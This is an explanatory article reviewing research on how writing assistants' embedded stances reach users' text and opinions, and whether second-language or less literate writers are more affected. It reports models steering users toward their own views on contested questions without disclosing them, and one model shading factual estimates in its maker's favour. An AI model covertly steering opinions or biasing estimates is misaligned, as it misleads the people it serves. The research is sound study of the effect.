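# Unequal susceptibility to writing-assistant influence across language proficiency and literacy

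## The question and the measures used to answer it

A writing assistant is software that offers text while a person writes. It may propose the next word, finish a sentence or rewrite a whole draft, and its text can express an opinion that the writer did not choose. Whether such opinions influence people in general is a separate and easier question than whether they influence some people more than others. This second question matters most for people who write in a second language, have difficulty reading and writing, or have little time.

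*AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Newport City Council, in Wales, faced a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints in November 2026. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand to AI, including consultations on local plans in the United Kingdom. In almost all of these cases, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the procedure themselves.

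Suppose a council asks residents whether to close a shopping street to cars, and two of them write their replies with the same assistant. One is a retired driver who grew up speaking English. The other is a shopkeeper who grew up speaking Polish and learned English as an adult. Both type "Closing the street to cars would" and pause, and the assistant suggests "make the area safer and more welcoming for families". The driver ignores the suggestion and complains about parking. The shopkeeper had meant to complain about deliveries but cannot find the wording, and the suggestion is in good English, so the shopkeeper accepts it with one keypress.

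The case does not establish that the assistant swayed the shopkeeper more, or that language was the reason. The shopkeeper may pause more often and so see more suggestions. The shopkeeper may also delete the phrase when rereading the letter, or send the letter unchanged and still think the closure is a bad idea. Each of these possibilities needs its own measurement.

### Kinds of assistant and what they can carry

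*A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (Lee, Gero and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research on these tools by task, user, technology, interaction and ecosystem. The most important differences for influence on the writer are how much text a tool offers at once and what the writer must do to refuse it.

Word prediction, familiar from phone keyboards, offers one or a few likely next words. An inline suggestion is a longer piece of text shown at the cursor, which the writer accepts with a key or ignores by typing on. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to suggest up to ten words in light grey, which participants could accept with the Tab key. Some systems show several phrases together in a small list. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021)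 tested lists of one, three and six phrases of up to four words each, generated with GPT-2, a model far weaker than those in current products.

Ready-made replies are complete answers to a message, and the writer picks one. Rewriting tools go further and rewrite a draft or produce one from a short instruction. Gmail's "Help Me Write" does both, and can make a text more formal, longer or shorter. Google has offered it free to personal account holders in the United States since January 2026 (MacRumors, *Gmail Users Can Now Use These Three AI Features Without Paying*, 2026). With machine translation, the writer composes in one language and sends the software's wording in another, so the content starts with the writer but nearly all the final words come from the software.

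These tools do not cover all languages equally. Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* lists eight languages for Help Me Write, but only English for a proofreading feature that suggests changes to tone and style. Polish is not among the eight, so the shopkeeper in the example gets this help when writing in a second language but not in Polish.

The length of a suggestion also affects how people treat it. Buschek and colleagues describe earlier work by Arnold and colleagues, who had people write restaurant reviews on a phone. Participants took single words as guesses at what they were about to type, and phrases as proposals about what to say or how to say it.

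A proposal about what to say can have an embedded stance, meaning a view, framing or value that the suggested text carries, whether or not anyone intended it. In an experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), one participant wrote "Social media also helps to create a sense of community". Another began with the same three words and went on to cyberbullying and suicide. Both continuations are fluent and relevant, so an assistant that usually supplies one of them favours one side. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model may be opinionated by accident, and that its leaning may vary with the user and the product. Writers do take up such leanings on average. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports this effect in two experiments with 2,582 people.

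### Four groups that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "vulnerable" users of writing assistants tend to run together people whose difficulties have little in common.

Non-native writers are people writing in a language other than their first, at any level of proficiency. A non-native writer may be a professor who writes superbly in Portuguese but may not fully command the language they are now writing in, including the shades of meaning that separate a neutral phrase from a loaded one.

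People with low literacy have difficulty reading or writing ordinary text, often in their first language too. Suggestions that save them typing may also give them more to read, and they may find it harder to check a rewritten draft than to write a short one themselves.

Disability that affects writing is a separate factor, and it covers very different conditions. Someone with a motor impairment may have perfect command of the language but need a lot of effort for every keystroke. This gives them a strong reason to accept suggestions but doesn't make them worse at judging them. Dyslexia, by contrast, affects reading and spelling directly, so its effects overlap with those of low literacy, though its causes differ.

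Being short of time is temporary and can happen to anyone. It gives the writer fewer minutes to read a suggestion and review the text, but does not reduce the writer's skill.

One person can belong to all four groups, such as a dyslexic shopkeeper writing in English as a second language ten minutes before the consultation closes. But a result about one group does not carry over to another. For example, an experiment in which hurried native speakers accept more suggestions would not show whether second-language writers can detect a slant.

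### How to tell who is proficient

The usual measure of proficiency for non-native writers is the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which has six levels. A1 and A2 describe basic users, who can manage simple and familiar matters, B1 and B2 describe independent users, and C1 and C2 describe proficient users, with C2 close to native command. Each level is a summary of several abilities. The Council of Europe's *Structured overview of all CEFR scales* has separate scales for particular activities, such as understanding conversation between native speakers, and a person can reach a higher level on some than on others. A writer who reads English at C1 but writes it at B1 could judge a suggestion well and still struggle to produce an alternative.

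The overview also contains a self-assessment grid, so a CEFR level in a study may be the participant's own estimate. Buschek and colleagues gave their 156 participants an explanation of the scale and a link to it, which suggests that participants placed themselves rather than taking a test. By the reported percentages, 63 people were native speakers and 93 were not. Among the non-native speakers, 51 put themselves at C1 or C2, and only 10 at A1 or A2. Comparing "native" with "non-native" writers in this sample therefore largely means comparing native speakers with people who are already very good at English.

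Many studies have less information than this and use a proxy. Country of residence is a poor proxy. In the same sample, about 82 people lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, but only 63 people were native speakers, so at least 19 residents of those two countries were writing in a second language. Country of origin is not much better. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), a study of non-native English writers in India, warns that these writers may differ from non-native writers elsewhere because of India's linguistic diversity.

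Schooling also fails as a measure because it doesn't separate proficiency from literacy. A degree taken in Warsaw is good evidence that its holder reads and writes Polish well, but weak evidence about their English. Someone who left school at twelve in Manchester may be a native English speaker and still struggle with a council form.

Self-rated fluency is a closer measure of proficiency. Neveu and Gollan (2024) compared Spanish–English bilinguals' self-ratings with their scores on a picture-naming test. The self-ratings predicted the scores well but were sometimes misleading, and adding years of immersion in the language improved the prediction. Even a good rating loses information when researchers use it to split people into two groups. Gullifer, Kousaie and colleagues, in *Bilingual language experience as a multidimensional spectrum*, object that language experience varies continuously,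 while studies often sort bilinguals into two supposedly uniform groups. If writing assistants have a strong effect on writers at A2 and none at C2, such a split could hide the people of most interest.

### From the suggestion to the opinion

Influence, if it happens, passes through a chain of events: the assistant shows a suggestion, the writer accepts it, some of it survives editing, the surviving words give the text a stance, and the writer's own opinion moves. The early part of the chain is a matter of counting:

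**assistant words in the text = suggestions shown × acceptance rate × words per suggestion × share kept**

The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. "Words per suggestion" must be averaged over only the accepted suggestions, because Buschek and colleagues found that people were more likely to select longer phrases. "Share kept" is the fraction of accepted words that remain in the finished text. Dividing the result by the length of the text gives reliance, the share of the final text that came from the assistant.

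In a small preliminary study by Buschek and colleagues, 30 people wrote two emails each. The software showed 3,042 lists of suggestions, about 51 per email, and the writers accepted a phrase 455 times, a rate of 15% or about 7.6 acceptances per email. The finished emails averaged 49 words, of which 14.5 came from suggestions. Each acceptance therefore contributed about 1.9 words to the finished email, and reliance, the share of words that came from suggestions, was roughly 30%.

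Published acceptance rates need checking before they go into the formula. In their main study, Buschek and colleagues counted a suggestion as accepted only if it remained in the final email, and they divided by the number of lists, regardless of how many phrases each contained. Their average of 14.8% therefore already excludes some deleted suggestions, and multiplying it by the full share kept would subtract those deletions twice. The rate also depends on whether the denominator is lists or phrases. Writers accepted a phrase from 19% of the six-phrase lists, but they chose even the top phrase in fewer than 6% of them.

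The number of suggestions "shown" may also overstate how many people saw. The lists in this study appeared a quarter of a second after the last keypress, and a person who kept typing dismissed them, perhaps without looking. The assistant that Jakesch and colleagues built on GPT-3 waited for a pause of three quarters of a second, and its text arrived about a second and a half after the writer stopped. Because both designs respond to pauses, the number of suggestions a person gets depends partly on how they type.

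A rewriting tool makes one long suggestion, so the result of the formula depends almost entirely on the share kept. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a paragraph from each writer's rating, notes or full text, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it 23% of the time, mostly by a few characters. A hundred-word paragraph accepted unchanged contains about seven times as many words as the suggestions left in an average email above. If the tool started from a draft, however, some of those hundred words may be the writer's own, so a fair count has to compare the paragraph with the draft.

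Word counts don't measure the stance a text takes. "Please let me know" became ten to twenty times as common with suggestions in two of the email tasks that Buschek and colleagues set, but the phrase expresses no political view. To measure stance, Jakesch and colleagues had other people read the posts sentence by sentence and mark each sentence as arguing that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. When two readers marked the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time.

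The last link, attitude shift, is a change in the opinion a person reports after writing, as distinct from the opinion in the text. Jakesch and colleagues randomly gave participants an assistant that leaned one way, an assistant that leaned the other way, or no assistant. After the writing task, they asked participants whether social media is good for society, placing other material before the question to make its purpose less obvious. Comparing the groups shows the difference in their average opinions but not which individuals' opinions shifted, so testing whether non-native writers shifted more requires enough of them in each group.

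### More exposure or more susceptibility

Groups can differ at any link, and differences at different links can produce the same total. The figures below are invented.

| Writer | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Words per suggestion | Share kept | Assistant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15% | 4 | 50% | 12 |
| B | 80 | 15% | 4 | 50% | 24 |
| C | 40 | 30% | 4 | 50% | 24 |
| D | 40 | 15% | 4 | 100% | 24 |

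Writers B, C and D all end up with twice as many assistant words as A. B treats each suggestion exactly as A does but has greater exposure, which is measured by how many suggestions a writer is shown and for how long. C accepts more readily and D edits less, so both take more from the same exposure. This difference is one of susceptibility, which is how far a writer's text or opinion moves for a given exposure. The distinction matters in practice because a longer delay before the grey text appears would help B but might do little for D. It also matters for second-language writers. Earlier research cited in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* found that they pause after shorter stretches of writing, so they may see more suggestions.

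Seeing an assistant's suggestions may influence writers even when they seem careful about which ones they accept. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they considered. Writers who get fewer ideas from elsewhere, because writing in the language is hard or the deadline is close, might rely more on the assistant's selection. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require more than acceptance rates.

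There are two hypotheses to examine for each group. The first is that its members accept more of an assistant's suggestions than other writers do. The second is that, as a result, they absorb more of its stance, both in the text they send and in the opinion they hold afterwards. This causal link needs separate evidence. People might accept many more polite formulas but no more arguments, in which case the first hypothesis would be true and the second false. They might also accept suggestions at the ordinary rate but miss the slant in them, which would raise absorption without any extra acceptance. The emails in the study by Buschek and colleagues were a birthday greeting, a request for a reference, an interview confirmation and a message to the city administration about an expiring identity card. These tasks can show who accepts more text, but an experiment needs a topic people can disagree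 about to show who absorbs more opinion.

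## How an assistant's stance reaches the text and the writer

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 adults in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. They chose this question because people disagree about it, but few hold views too fixed to discuss. 507 participants wrote unaided, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that opposed it. The background questions covered age, gender, political leaning and education, but not first language, so the results cannot be compared by first language.

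To slant GPT-3's suggestions, the researchers put a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model's continuations did too, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. The figure fell to 62% when the model finished a sentence the participant had begun. A person who gets stuck before starting a sentence would therefore receive more slanted suggestions than one who gets stuck halfway through, which matters if writers at different levels of proficiency pause in different places.

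### How far a slanted assistant moves people

People who had no assistant wrote posts that were slightly critical of social media, with 38% of sentences arguing that it is bad for society and 28% that it is good. Compared with this group, participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

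The model influenced participants' posts even though they wrote, on average, 63% of their sentences without its help. They shared another 25% with the model and accepted only 11.5% whole. About one in four participants accepted none of its suggestions, while one in ten let it write more than three quarters of the post. The effect on the text was larger among people who finished quickly, but it also appeared among those who took four to six minutes.

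The assistants also shifted writers' opinions, though by less than they shifted the posts. In the later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant answered that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Jakesch and colleagues express the shifts as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. It was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If answers followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would mean that a randomly chosen user of the favourable assistant had a higher opinion of social media than a randomly chosen control participant about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. For the opinions expressed in the posts, d was about 0.5. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the slant in the text did not carry over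 to the writers' own opinions.

Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those whose view it supported said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those it contradicted, the figure was 30%, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced. This is understandable, since each suggestion could be reasonable by itself and nobody saw the other assistant's version. Most participants also thought that the assistant knew its subject. Of those it agreed with, 84% said it had expertise, and only 15% of those it disagreed with said it had none.

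A central weakness of the experiment is that the researchers did not measure opinions beforehand, because they worried that people who had just stated a view would stick to it. Instead, they asked participants afterwards what they used to think and sorted them into "supported" and "contradicted" groups, but the assistant had shifted those recollections as well. The main comparison, between randomly assigned groups, does not depend on the recollections, but it covers only one topic, one sitting and a model with a deliberately strong slant.

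Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, addressed some of this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). In the first of their two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some wrote with GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group saw a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without help. The fullest press account is Dolan's (2026) *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

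People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The assistant had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone do not seem to explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants who used the assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while the control group did not. This fills the gap left by Jakesch and colleagues and extends the finding to subjects on which many people already have firm views. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant began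 with "In my view", and the assistant supplied both a position and a legal argument: the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and telling participants about the bias did not reduce the shift.

In the first experiment, about 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, yet Dolan reports that their attitudes also shifted. If so, acceptance rates don't measure all of the assistant's influence.

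However, the researchers randomised only who got an assistant. Participants chose whether to use its text, so the 30% who refused it may have differed from the control group before they started writing. If they already favoured testing and had plenty to say, they would appear to have shifted even though their views had not changed. If they refused the text because they disagreed with it, the true shift would be larger than the measured one. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant opposed their likely view, which supports the second explanation but does not prove it. A cleaner test would randomly assign some writers to see suggestions that they cannot insert into their text.

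Both experiments also end soon after the writing, so they don't show whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with daily use of the same assistant.

### What writers do with a suggestion

*Reactive Writers* studies what happens between an assistant's suggestion and the finished text. The researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States and the United Kingdom immediately after they wrote about social media with a slanted GPT-3 assistant. They replayed each session on screen, paused when a suggestion appeared and asked what the person had been thinking. They then analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so their figures describe that experiment in more detail but do not replicate it.

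*Reactive Writers* describes a process that starts with attention capture. When a writer pauses to think, grey text appears at the cursor, and the writer reads it. One participant said of these moments, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing". In the study's logs, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds per session. Based on where people in the control group paused, the researchers estimated that the same software would have shown them suggestions for 72 seconds. They attribute the difference, about 40 seconds, to reading and judging suggestions.

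The next step is inclusion by agreement. Once a sentence is on the screen, the writer only has to decide whether it is acceptable, rather than work out what to say, and the standard can be low. One participant kept suggestions because they "didn't contradict" the planned argument. Another had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because they "weren't wrong". Each decision was defensible, but together they moved the post away from what the writer had planned.

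Good prose also made participants readier to accept suggestions. Several admired the suggestions regardless of their content, and some took the polish as evidence of knowledge. One said that the vocabulary and sentence structure sounded like someone who had researched the topic, and that this was why they "started believing in it". That participant and another read the suggestions in full for the first few sentences, then began pressing Tab before reaching the end. For people writing in a weaker language, this is the most worrying observation in the interviews, because the gap between their own sentences and the model's is likely to be wider. But the study did not compare levels of proficiency, so it cannot show that such writers trust polished text more.

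Three of the 19 remained irritated by the assistant, and their trust in it did not grow. One of them, a trained writer, disliked where the suggestions were going and typed fast enough to stop them from appearing. Only people who can produce sentences quickly can avoid suggestions this way.

Writers later personalised the text they had accepted by shortening it, swapping in words they use more often or adding an example from their own lives. Some edits changed the meaning. One participant, unsure that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, deleted "overall" from a sentence saying that social media is, overall, good for society. But the underlying idea usually survived. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently", one person said. Even rejected suggestions could influence what people wrote about. Two participants disliked a suggestion so much that they argued against it,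 and so wrote about a subject the assistant had raised.

The logs fit this account. The researchers sorted the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and contact with friends. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the post by 3.97. If 20% of people would have mentioned bullying anyway, the odds would rise from 1:4 to about 1:1, so about half would mention it. When the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves, the factor was 1.65, which would raise the same 20% to about 29%. Each suggestion on a topic was also associated with about two more self-written words on that topic.

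Those numbers probably overstate the assistant's influence. An inline suggestion continues what the writer has already typed, so someone who starts a sentence about bullying will tend to receive suggestions about bullying. Some of the association is therefore due to the writer's influence on the suggestions. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable and shows the same pattern. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family.

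### Four explanations for a changed opinion

It is easier to explain how a suggestion gets into a post than why it changes the writer's opinion. The simplest explanation is that the assistant provides new information, by mentioning an argument that the writer had not considered and finds convincing. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, while persuasion by argument should build up gradually. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since a suggestion could arrive before the writer finished the first sentence. The comparison with the fixed list is better evidence. If information alone changed opinions, the list should have changed them as much as the suggestions did, unless people skimmed the list but read the suggestions properly.

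Another possibility is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own beliefs. A writer who opposes testing but has produced a paragraph in favour of it can reduce the discomfort by opposing testing less. In the usual experiment, described in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, students write a forceful essay against their own view. Some get the impression that they are free to refuse, and others that they have little choice. Those who feel free have no good excuse for what they wrote, so the theory predicts they will change their minds more.

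A replication across many laboratories found no significant difference in attitude change between the high-choice and low-choice groups, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (2024). Attitude change did differ between people who wrote against their own view and people who wrote a neutral essay. Writing one side of an argument therefore seems able to change opinions, but the lack of a difference between the choice groups undermines the claim that dissonance is the reason.

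According to self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by observing what they do, even when they feel no discomfort. *Optimizing the ingredients for imagery-based interpretation bias modification for depressed mood*, a study of a treatment technique, sums this up as "as I hear myself talk, I learn what I believe". For example, a writer looks back at their post about the benefits of social media and concludes that they must be fairly positive about it. The theory fits the interviews well, because people who felt in full control had good reason to treat the text as their own. But it should apply most to people without a firm opinion, which makes the shifts on the death penalty and fracking harder to explain this way.

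Under biased scanning, the assistant affects what comes to mind. Its suggestions keep one side's arguments in working memory, so those arguments are the easiest to recall when the writer takes the survey a few minutes later. This can happen even if the writer accepts no suggestions, which makes biased scanning a natural explanation for the result among the 30% who took no text. But those writers may also have written more slanted sentences of their own and then drawn conclusions from them. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to separate dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning.

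The explanations lead to different predictions about unequal susceptibility. If people infer their opinions from their own text, a group that accepts more slanted sentences should also change its opinions more. If the effect comes from new arguments or from what is easiest to recall, its size should depend on how much of the suggestion the writer reads and understands. A person with limited English might then send a heavily slanted letter but keep their old opinion because they did not fully understand the argument.

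### Whether ordinary assistants lean

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the assistant's slant. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, who worked on both, calling bias deliberately built into AI products "a very plausible scenario". But most people use assistants that nobody has told to promote a view, and the results matter less to them if those assistants are neutral.

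Language models in late 2024 were often not neutral when asked to write about political issues. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 212 such issues with writing requests taken from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and tested eight models. On at least 70% of the issues, each model took one position, which could be neutral, in most of its texts. GPT-4o-mini had a consistent position on 180 issues and took a side on 111 of them. For example, it favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions. It was reliably neutral on the impact of social media on society, the topic used by Jakesch and colleagues, so without instructions to take a side it would have been a poor substitute for the slanted assistants in their experiment.

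More recent models differ more from one another. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used the same method in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election, testing six models with 107 policy proposals and 77 kinds of writing task. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the proposals. Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided support on 50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 38. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any proposal. The wording of the requests may partly explain this, since a "neutral" request could read "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already asks for one side.

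None of the six assistants was measurably closer to one Swedish party than to the others, but their answers could differ widely on single issues. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), while the other five averaged +0.83.

Asking for an essay is different from asking for help in deciding what to think. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two across 220 contested questions and six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6. The researchers first made each model choose a side and treated that choice as the model's position. In new conversations, they then asked the model to argue for a given side, to help a user think through a question the user had been asked, or to advise a user who faced the decision personally. In the last two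 cases, the user always mentioned leaning one way.

Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4. After converting the scores so that positive numbers favour the model's own side, the researchers compared the reply to a user who leaned towards that side (*a*) with the reply to a user who leaned against it (*b*):

**own influence = (a + b) / 2**

**ask influence = (a − b) / 2**

If a model simply follows the user, it scores +4 and −4, so own influence is 0 and ask influence is 4. If the scores are +3 and +1, the reply favours the model's side whatever the user thinks, so own influence is 2 and ask influence is 1.

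When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so almost perfectly, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and an own influence close to zero. When the user wanted help thinking or deciding, every model's replies moved towards its own side. If the user leaned against that side, 46% of the replies to the posed questions criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% if the user leaned towards it. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had its own view.

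The pull varied by product and was more than four times stronger on moral dilemmas than on public policy. On policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two other models mostly followed the user's lean, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of replies, and Grok 4.6 pushed towards its own side. The general finding that current models lean when they advise is solid, but it is weakest on policy questions like those in a council consultation. Pradhan and colleagues also used only one English wording for each kind of request and did not test text inserted into someone's draft.

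An assistant's stance can also affect its factual answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such preference on this question. Many of the effects in the paper were small, and some of the tasks were artificial. Still, slant is harder to recognise in an estimate than in an opinion.

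These studies suggest that, for someone writing to the council, much depends on the instruction they give the assistant. A shopkeeper who asks for a letter objecting to the street closure because of deliveries will very probably get one. In the Swedish tests, models told to write against a proposal did so at least 97% of the time. A shopkeeper who types only "help me answer this consultation" leaves the position to the assistant, which may not take one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a user study in which extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. If the shopkeeper wanted to object, the council would not learn that from a neutral letter.

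## How often non-native writers see and accept suggestions

Non-native writers tend to end up with more of the assistant's words in their text than native writers do. They may see more suggestions, accept a larger share of them, or both. The experiments measure acceptance much better than exposure.

### The email experiment

In the main study by Buschek and colleagues, each of the 156 participants wrote four short emails, one without suggestions and the others with lists of one, three or six phrases. On average, native speakers accepted a phrase from 12% of the lists they saw, and non-native speakers from 17%.

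The gap between native and non-native speakers in accepting suggestions depended on how many phrases the list showed. With one phrase, being a non-native speaker made no significant difference to the odds of accepting a suggestion (p = 0.74, so a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about three times in four if the groups were alike). Compared with one phrase, three phrases raised native speakers' odds by 49%, and six raised them by no more than that. Non-native speakers' odds rose by a further 36% with three phrases and a further 92% with six, so overall they doubled with three (1.49 × 1.36 ≈ 2.0) and nearly tripled with six (1.49 × 1.92 ≈ 2.9).

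So the difference in acceptance appears when writers have a choice of wording. Perhaps non-native writers often know what they want to say but find it easier to recognise a good phrase than to produce one. Buschek and colleagues also raise the possibility that non-native speakers have more trouble spotting what is wrong with a suggestion. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Non-native participants were more likely to report that the suggestions had led them to use different words and phrases, but either explanation could account for that.

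It would be a mistake to apply the 17% and 12% figures to an assistant that shows a single grey suggestion, as the assistants in the opinion experiments did. For that design, the study gives no good evidence of a difference in acceptance, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

The groups differed more clearly in how much suggested text their emails contained. Non-native speakers' emails averaged 21.4 words from suggestions, compared with 14.5 for native speakers, and the model estimated a 51% increase. Both groups wrote emails of about 46 words, so suggestions supplied a little under a third of the words for native speakers and nearly half for non-native speakers. Editing explains little of this gap, because the two groups changed similar shares of the phrases they accepted (20% and 22%).

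Only 20 participants, or 13% of the sample, placed themselves at B1 or below, so the non-native average is poor evidence of how weaker writers behave. They might accept far more suggestions, or they might accept few because they cannot read the phrases fast enough. The model also matters. A quarter of the participants named the quality of GPT-2's suggestions as something to improve. If the phrases were better, native speakers might accept more of them too, which would narrow the gap.

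### Why slow writers may see more suggestions

The 51% figure is puzzling given the acceptance rates. The gap in suggested words did not change significantly with the length of the list, so it seems to have existed in the one-phrase condition too, where the two groups accepted suggestions at about the same rate. If they also kept phrases of similar length, non-native writers probably had more suggested words because they saw more suggestions.

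This inference comes from the formula, not from a count of the lists each group saw, and a different calculation weakens it. Across all conditions, non-native speakers' acceptance rate was about 1.4 times that of native speakers, and their emails contained about 1.5 times as many suggested words. On those averages, the difference in acceptance explains nearly the whole gap, and exposure explains little. Both calculations are rough. The researchers released their data, so it should be possible to settle the question by counting the lists each group saw.

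The timings make it plausible that non-native speakers saw more suggestions. They took 238 seconds per email, including the time to read the instructions, while native speakers took 168. The suggestions did not cause this gap, because it was even larger without them (234 seconds against 140). The software showed a list a quarter of a second after the last keypress, so people who took longer to write the same number of words had more opportunities to trigger one. But total time is an imperfect guide to the number of pauses, which determines how many lists appear. A writer who stops once for ten seconds gets one list and plenty of time to read it, while a writer who stops ten times for a second each gets ten lists.

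Because second-language writers pause after shorter stretches of text, they should see more lists of suggestions. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat and colleagues designed their software to show a suggestion whenever a writer paused. In trials, even the slower typists left less than 300 milliseconds between keystrokes while typing continuously, so the researchers counted any longer gap as a pause. However, all 14 participants were non-native speakers, and the researchers did not compare how often they paused with a native group. It is reasonable to predict that second-language writers see more suggestions, but none of these studies tested this directly.

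Bhat and colleagues observed how people use a suggestion that arrives during a pause. The participants, Indian students and recent graduates, reviewed one film unaided and then another with GPT-2, which the researchers had trained on either favourable or unfavourable film reviews. They thought aloud as they wrote and later explained their decisions while watching a recording.

Whether writers read and accepted suggestions depended largely on whether they already knew what to write. One participant had no idea how to continue after the first sentence and took the direction the software suggested. Others had a sentence ready and deliberately avoided reading the grey suggestion text so they wouldn't forget it. Writers often replaced their own wording with the assistant's. One had typed that a film was "warm and funny", noticed the word "heartwarming" in a suggestion, and changed the phrase to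 "funny and heartwarming". But the researchers saw no case in which a writer replaced an idea they had already formed with one from a suggestion.

If second-language writers mostly pause to find words, the extra suggestions they see might change their phrasing more than their arguments. Writers who pause because they have nothing to say are more exposed to the assistant's ideas, and native speakers also pause for that reason. This conjecture is based on 14 people, all of whom had gone to school in English.

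Participants who strongly disagreed with their assistant's slant mostly rejected its opinions, sometimes with irritation, or kept a suggested sentence but reversed its meaning. Those who disagreed less found the suggestions harder to resist. One person who gave a film 5 out of 10 became more negative while writing, partly because they mistakenly believed the suggestions reflected online opinion of the film.

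Showing suggestions after a pause also makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret. With a delay of a quarter of a second, a slow typist can trigger a list between two letters of the same word. Buschek and colleagues found this pattern in their logs, where some people typed steadily but slowly enough that lists kept appearing. Each ignored list lowers the acceptance rate. Suppose two people each accept six phrases when they are stuck. The faster typist sees 40 lists and has a rate of 15%. The slower one sees the same 40 plus another 20 between keystrokes and has a rate of 10%, even though both responded the same way when they needed help. If two groups have equal rates, the slower writers could therefore be more willing to accept suggestions.

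The acceptance rate looks very different when suggestions appear only on request. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people, just over half of them native English speakers, a version of GPT-3.5 that offered up to five continuations of a cover letter each time they pressed Tab. Participants accepted a continuation after about two thirds of their requests. The researchers did not compare overall acceptance between native and non-native speakers, but native language did not significantly predict what share of the accepted suggestions contained errors planted by the researchers. The sample was small and fluent. All participants used English daily at work or in their studies, and on average they rated their confidence in writing it at 4.5 out of 5.

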